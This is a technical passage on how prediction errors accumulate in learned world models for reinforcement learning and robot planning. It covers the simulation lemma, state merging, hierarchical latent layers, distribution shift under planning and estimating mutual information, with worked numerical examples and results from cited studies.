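Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, and call the total its return. Suppose also that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance ε of the true one. How far can the model's predicted return for a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) be from the true return?

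As with the coarse model of the fly, each step adds at most ε to the total variation error, so after t steps the true and predicted distributions over states differ by at most tε. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step t also differ by at most tε. If the model has the reward function right, then

return error ≤ ε(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this bound the simulation lemma. With a per-step error of ε = 0.001 and a horizon of H = 100 steps, the error in the return is at most 4.95 out of a possible 100. For 200 steps it is at most 19.9 out of 200, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles the maximum error as a share of the possible return, from about 5% to about 10%.

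Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this sum eventually counts more misplaced probability than there is. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it, which gives

return error ≤ H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε.

The new bound is 4.8 for 100 steps and about 2,050 for 3,000 steps. For 3,000 steps, the original lemma gives about 4,500, which is more than the largest possible return. The new bound cannot be improved, because the error equals it exactly when a machine yields a reward of 1 at every step forever and the model wrongly assigns it a probability ε of breaking permanently at each step.

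Planning doubles the bound because the estimated return may be too low for the best policy by the full error and too high for the recommended policy by the same amount. The recommended policy can therefore fall short of the best one by 9.6 out of 100. But if the influence of past states in the real process fades at a mixing rate of 0.1, the state error levels off at 0.01 and the return error is at most 1 out of 100.

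The lemma is hard to apply to a predictor that outputs a single latent state. If the prediction and the truth differ only in the last decimal place, the total variation distance between them is already 1. Engineers therefore measure the distance between the predicted and true state vectors. The growth of this error depends on L, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the error after H steps as roughly εL^H/(L − 1) when L is above 1, where ε is the one-step error. For L = 1.1, a hundred steps can multiply the one-step error by about 138,000. For L = 1 the factor is 100, and for L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10.

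*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a network design that prevents predictions from growing exponentially. The network predicts the change in the state, and layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals to a standard size, limits how large that change can be. A prediction's distance from the starting state therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, though the predicted changes can still be in the wrong direction.

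### Merging states and summarising histories

A coarse layer also treats different situations as the same. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, merge two states if, for every action, the best achievable future reward differs between them by at most ε. Their agent discounts the future, so a reward t steps away counts for only βᵗ of its value. This gives it an effective horizon of N = 1/(1 − β) steps, which is also its largest possible return. A plan made with the merged states loses at most

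2εN².

One factor of N comes from prediction, because merging adds an error of up to ε to the estimated values at each step, and these errors can add up to εN over the effective horizon. The other factor comes from acting, because an agent that uses these values to compare two actions can lose up to 2εN at every decision, and it makes one at each step. For β = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.8 out of 20.

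In their experiments, merging often did much less harm than the bound allows. In a simulated taxi task with β = 0.95, setting ε slightly above 0.02 merged some states without losing any value, although the bound permits a loss of 16 out of 20. When ε exceeded about 0.025, the value dropped sharply because the merged states no longer contained information the taxi needed to finish its job.

Merging this way requires knowing the best achievable future rewards, which usually means solving the task first. Abel and colleagues also consider merging states with similar immediate rewards and similar probabilities of moving to each merged state. This doesn't require solving the task first, but their bound then grows with N³ and with the number of states.

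Robots rarely see the full state, so they have to summarise their history of observations and actions. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, in *Approximate Information State*, give two conditions for a useful summary. For every history and action, it must predict the next reward to within ε_r, and it must predict its own next value to within a distance δ. The error in the predicted return from any step onwards is then at most ε_r, plus δ times the reward still obtainable, plus the error from the next step onwards. If δ is a total variation distance, adding this up over H steps gives

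return error ≤ Hε_r + δH(H − 1)/2,

and planning again at most doubles it. With ε_r = 0 this is the simulation lemma, because a full state with a slightly wrong model also meets the two conditions. So do merged states with similar rewards and transitions, and for these the new bound improves on that of Abel and colleagues by a factor of N.

The conditions resemble mediation in that the history must add little once the summary is known, but they apply only to predicting rewards and the summary's own future. A robot's summary can therefore leave out a film playing on a television in view, whereas a latent that mediates between successive camera images has to include the film, because one frame helps predict the next.

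### Adding layers and slowing them down

Suppose a lower summary has errors ε₁ and δ₁, and an upper summary computed from it has errors ε₂ and δ₂ relative to the lower layer's model. By the same argument as for stacked causal models, the upper summary's errors relative to the real process are at most ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. With three layers, each with δ = 0.001 and no reward error, the predicted return over 100 steps is off by at most 14.9. This bound grows linearly with the number of layers and quadratically with the horizon.

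David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), studies layers that simplify states and actions together. In a house with four rooms, for example, each room could be one abstract state, and each abstract action could be a rule for moving around a room until the agent leaves it. Under certain assumptions about how the hierarchy is built, the loss grows linearly with the number of levels.

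A slower layer can reduce the bound because it makes fewer predictions. If it jumps k steps at a time and each jump has a total variation error of δₖ, the return error is at most δₖH(H/k − 1)/2, not counting errors in the rewards within a jump. For H = 100, k = 10 and δₖ = 0.001, this is 0.45. But if each jump chains ten fine steps, each with an error of 0.001, δₖ can reach 0.01 and the bound rises to 4.5. The slower layer therefore has to learn long jumps directly and predict them more accurately than chained short steps would.

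### How fast errors grow in practice

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares the predictions of a fast layer and a slow layer on recordings of real robot arms. To predict two seconds ahead, the fast layer takes up to 16 steps, while the slow layer takes one. The fast layer was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the slow layer was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. The slow layer's single step starts with a larger error, but it avoids the error that accumulates over the fast layer's repeated steps.

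*SmallWorlds* (2025) compared the prediction errors of four world models over increasingly long rollouts. MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before, had relatively low errors at first, but they then grew exponentially. The other three models' errors grew much less, perhaps because these models gradually lose information about the starting state and instead predict from the general dynamics they have learned. In the spinning-object task, errors even fell at long horizons, probably because the object eventually came to rest.

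*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) tested a one-layer model similar to LeWorldModel (LeWM), a compact world model that learns from images. The model's predictions began to drift substantially after 50 steps in several robot tasks, and by step 100 they were badly corrupted in all three of the longer tasks. Predictions from a model trained with a different method degraded less. The comparison covers only one recording for each of six tasks, so it can't establish how fast the error grows.

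*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a slow layer to LeWM without retraining the original model. The mean squared error was 0.081 for the first jump, 0.104 for a second jump from the true intermediate state, and 0.216 when the second jump started from the model's own prediction. If a jump never stretches distances (L = 1), the bound on the error after two jumps is (√0.081 + √0.104)², or 0.37. If the two errors were unrelated and the first passed through the second jump at full size, their mean squares would add up to 0.185. The measured 0.216 lies between these figures, so there is no sign of amplification, although two jumps are too few to reveal exponential growth.

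Success rates fall faster than one might expect from these errors. In Push-T, a simulated robot must push a T-shaped block into position, and the goal is 25, 50 or 75 steps away. The table includes the LeWM results from Caselli and colleagues and the results *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports for a larger model, DINO-WM.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
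| LeWM, one layer | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| LeWM with an added slow layer | 89% | 39% | 15% |
| DINO-WM, one layer | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| DINO-WM with a slow layer | 89% | 78% | 61% |

If every stretch of 25 steps had the same independent risk of failure, one-layer LeWM would succeed 88 per cent of the time at 50 steps and 83 per cent at 75. Its actual success rate falls much more steeply, possibly because errors accumulate. DINO-WM with a slow layer comes much closer to the rates a constant risk would give it, which are 79 and 70 per cent. But longer tasks also require the planner to search through many more action sequences, so prediction errors are only part of the explanation.

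The slow layer's largest gain was on a task where a real robot arm had to pick up a cup and place it somewhere else. It raised the success rate from 0 to 70 per cent over 50 trials, but for a different reason. The arm first has to move away from its goal position to fetch the cup, and a planner that only chooses actions that bring it closer to the goal image never does this.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with one to four layers on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Success rose from 18 per cent with one layer to 39 per cent with two and 73 per cent with three, then fell to 63 per cent with four, a drop small enough to be chance. When they planned with only the bottom layer of the three-layer model but measured the distance to the goal in the top layer's latent space, success was 22 per cent, so most of the gain required subgoals. Separate latent spaces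 also helped, since three layers that shared one space succeeded only about half as often.

On Push-T, their two-layer model did at least as well as the one-layer model, but models with three or four layers did worse, probably for lack of training data. Each added layer requires longer clips, and many Push-T recordings are too short. The three-layer model was trained on 58 per cent as many transitions per pass through the data as the one-layer model, and the four-layer model on only 14 per cent. The additive bound takes each layer's error as given, but adding a layer can reduce the training data for every layer.

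### When the planner chooses the data

The simulation lemma requires a small error in every state, but the mediation error is only an average over the data distribution. Suppose a summary of a warehouse omits a one-bit dependence between two forklifts that exists only while a certain gate is open, and the gate is open in one recorded moment in a million. The omission adds a millionth of a bit to the mediation error, which by Pinsker's inequality means misjudging probabilities by at most 0.06 percentage points. If a planner then keeps the gate open because the shortest route runs through it, the same omission adds nearly a full bit. In general, if a planner visits every state at most C times as often as it appears in the data, the average error can rise by a factor of up to C, which here is a million.

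Planners also tend to choose plans whose returns the model overestimates, because they pick the plan with the highest predicted return. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's errors about their returns are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The chosen plan's return will then fall short of the prediction by 3.2 points on average, even though the model is unbiased.

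Caselli and colleagues observed something similar when they replaced the recorded macro-actions with ones chosen by the planner. The error at the first waypoint rose from 0.081 to 0.347, while the error at the end fell from 0.216 to 0.011. The planner had found macro-actions that appeared to reach the goal almost perfectly through a waypoint far from the recorded path. These waypoints were poor targets, though unusual waypoints aren't necessarily bad. With goals 50 steps away, the robot succeeded 73 per cent of the time when its subgoals were real future states from the recordings, and 39 per cent of the time when they came from the planner.

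*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma for this situation, with one term for the model's average error on the data and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected it. Let ε be the average error, and let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' choices of action in any state. For H steps, the argument gives

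return error ≤ εH(H − 1)/2 + ε_πH(H + 1).

The second term includes the difference between the two policies twice, once for the real environment and once for the model. For H = 100 and ε_π = 0.01 it is 101, more than the largest possible return. The guarantee can therefore be vacuous even if the planner acts differently from the data collector only one time in a hundred.

One remedy is to keep the planner close to its data. When Caselli and colleagues restricted the search to small variations on recorded macro-actions, success rose from 39 to 49 per cent at 50 steps and from 15 to 33 per cent at 75. Another remedy is to train many models and trust a plan less when their predictions differ. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses 100 models, because small errors in the ensemble's uncertainty estimates also grow over long rollouts.

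Worst-case measures don't depend on how often the data visits a state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that progress has to come from the training objective, since the simulation lemma cannot be tightened much further, and proposes an objective that minimises a worst-case error instead of an average. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) tracks the set of states that are still possible instead of using probabilities. If a program that sees the full state rounds positions to within 1 centimetre, and the dynamics never increase distances, then predictions of the next rounded position from the current one can be off by at most 4 centimetres, whatever the planner does. But such methods give unlikely possibilities as much weight as likely ones, which can make a robot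 too cautious to be useful.

The robot can also collect new data with its current planner and retrain. Moments with the gate open are then no longer rare, so the missing dependence shows up in the average at nearly its full size. The new average still describes only the planner that collected the data, so the robot may have to repeat the process until its plans stop changing. It also has to visit the states that its model gets wrong, which may be expensive or dangerous.

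### Starting again from what the robot sees

Frequent observation limits how long errors can accumulate. If the agent sees the true state every m steps and restarts its rollout from there, the total gap between predicted and actual rewards is at most εH(m − 1)/2. For ε = 0.001, H = 100 and m = 10, this bound is 0.45, compared with 4.95 without restarts.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested how errors persist without such corrections by inserting a made-up fact into the latent state of a model that predicts in text. When the model used its own predictions as input, the made-up fact continued to affect later predictions. Its influence faded when the model reasoned to the later state without using earlier predictions.

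Replanning from new observations does not always help, however. For goals 75 steps away, LeWM with the restricted search succeeded 33 per cent of the time when it updated its subgoals and 22 per cent when it followed a fixed list. At 50 steps, it succeeded 49 per cent of the time with updating and 64 per cent with the fixed list. Caselli and colleagues suggest that repeated replanning can disrupt an already good plan. A new observation also does not help if the encoder discards the detail that matters. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several such remedies are useful but none eliminates the problem.

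### Summaries trained for prediction alone

Few learned summaries are trained for mediation. H-JEPA trains each layer to predict its own next latent state, with an added term that spreads the latent states out so that the encoder can't make them all identical. This rewards the encoder for keeping whatever is easy to predict. In AntMaze, the upper layers kept the robot's position and lost much of the detail of its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. That is a sensible summary, like recording which room the fly is in. But the upper layers dropped little in environments where the fastest-changing part of the state changed less than twice as quickly as the slowest.

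The same objective failed on DROID, a collection of robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects differ between recordings. The background was the easiest thing to predict, so the encoder kept the scene's identity and discarded the robot, and planning success fell to zero. In natural-latent terms, the scene's identity is highly redundant because any single frame reveals it, but it mediates badly because it doesn't account for the arm position that two successive frames share.

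Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training a network to infer the robot's action from two successive latent states, which makes the encoder retain information about the arm. With this addition, a second layer again improved the plans. The addition only partly replaces mediation, because it encourages the encoder to retain information about what the robot's actions change, but not about a person who walks through the room.

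One can also train a summary directly for planning. *Approximate Information State* proposes minimising a weighted sum of the squares of ε_r and δ. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) trains abstract states by maximising information and bounds the value lost in planning. These guarantees do not require full mediation. However, a summary that keeps only what one reward requires may discard detail that a new task depends on.

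A world model needs more than a summary that mediates perfectly. In *The Plan*, Wentworth notes that natural latents may identify which variables belong in high-level laws but reveal little about the laws themselves. He also considers generating realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary an open problem, because it first requires a realistic boundary for the region. An upper layer that proposes subgoals has a similar problem, because each subgoal must correspond to a situation the robot can reach.

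### Measuring the leak

Engineers could check for mediation after training by estimating the conditional mutual information, but this takes enormous amounts of data. Suppose X, Y and Z each consist of ten yes-or-no variables, so each has 1,024 possible values. The simplest method uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. With many samples, it overestimates I(X;Y|Z) by about

1,023 · 1,023 · 1,024 / (2n ln 2) bits

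on average, where n is the number of samples. Reducing this error to 0.01 bits takes about 77 billion samples, and the latent states of image models are usually much larger than ten bits.

With continuous variables, no number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate of conditional mutual information without further assumptions. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips, and let Z be a random number whose twentieth decimal digit is even if the flips match and odd if they don't. I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit, but any method that treats nearby values of Z as equivalent will estimate it as nearly zero. Rare states may also be missing from the data. There is a 90 per cent chance that the warehouse gate is never open in 100,000 recorded moments, and no estimator could then detect a dependence that appears only when it is open.

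When latent states are large, two neural networks can be used to estimate I(X;Y|Z). One predicts Y from Z, the other predicts Y from X and Z, and the estimate is the second network's improvement in bits. It can be too high or too low, because either network may fall short of the best possible predictor. If adding X doesn't improve the prediction, the second network may have missed a connection that exists. The same caution applies to H-JEPA's upper layers, where Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover the robot's leg positions. Those networks could recover the positions poorly even if the layers still contained the information.

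Another option is a measure that is easier to estimate. *Approximate Information State* uses the maximum mean discrepancy for its learning algorithms. This is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over a chosen family of smooth functions, and a program can estimate it directly from samples. The bound on lost reward then depends on how well that family can represent the expected future reward, so the bound is loose when a small change in the latent state greatly changes the reward the agent can achieve.
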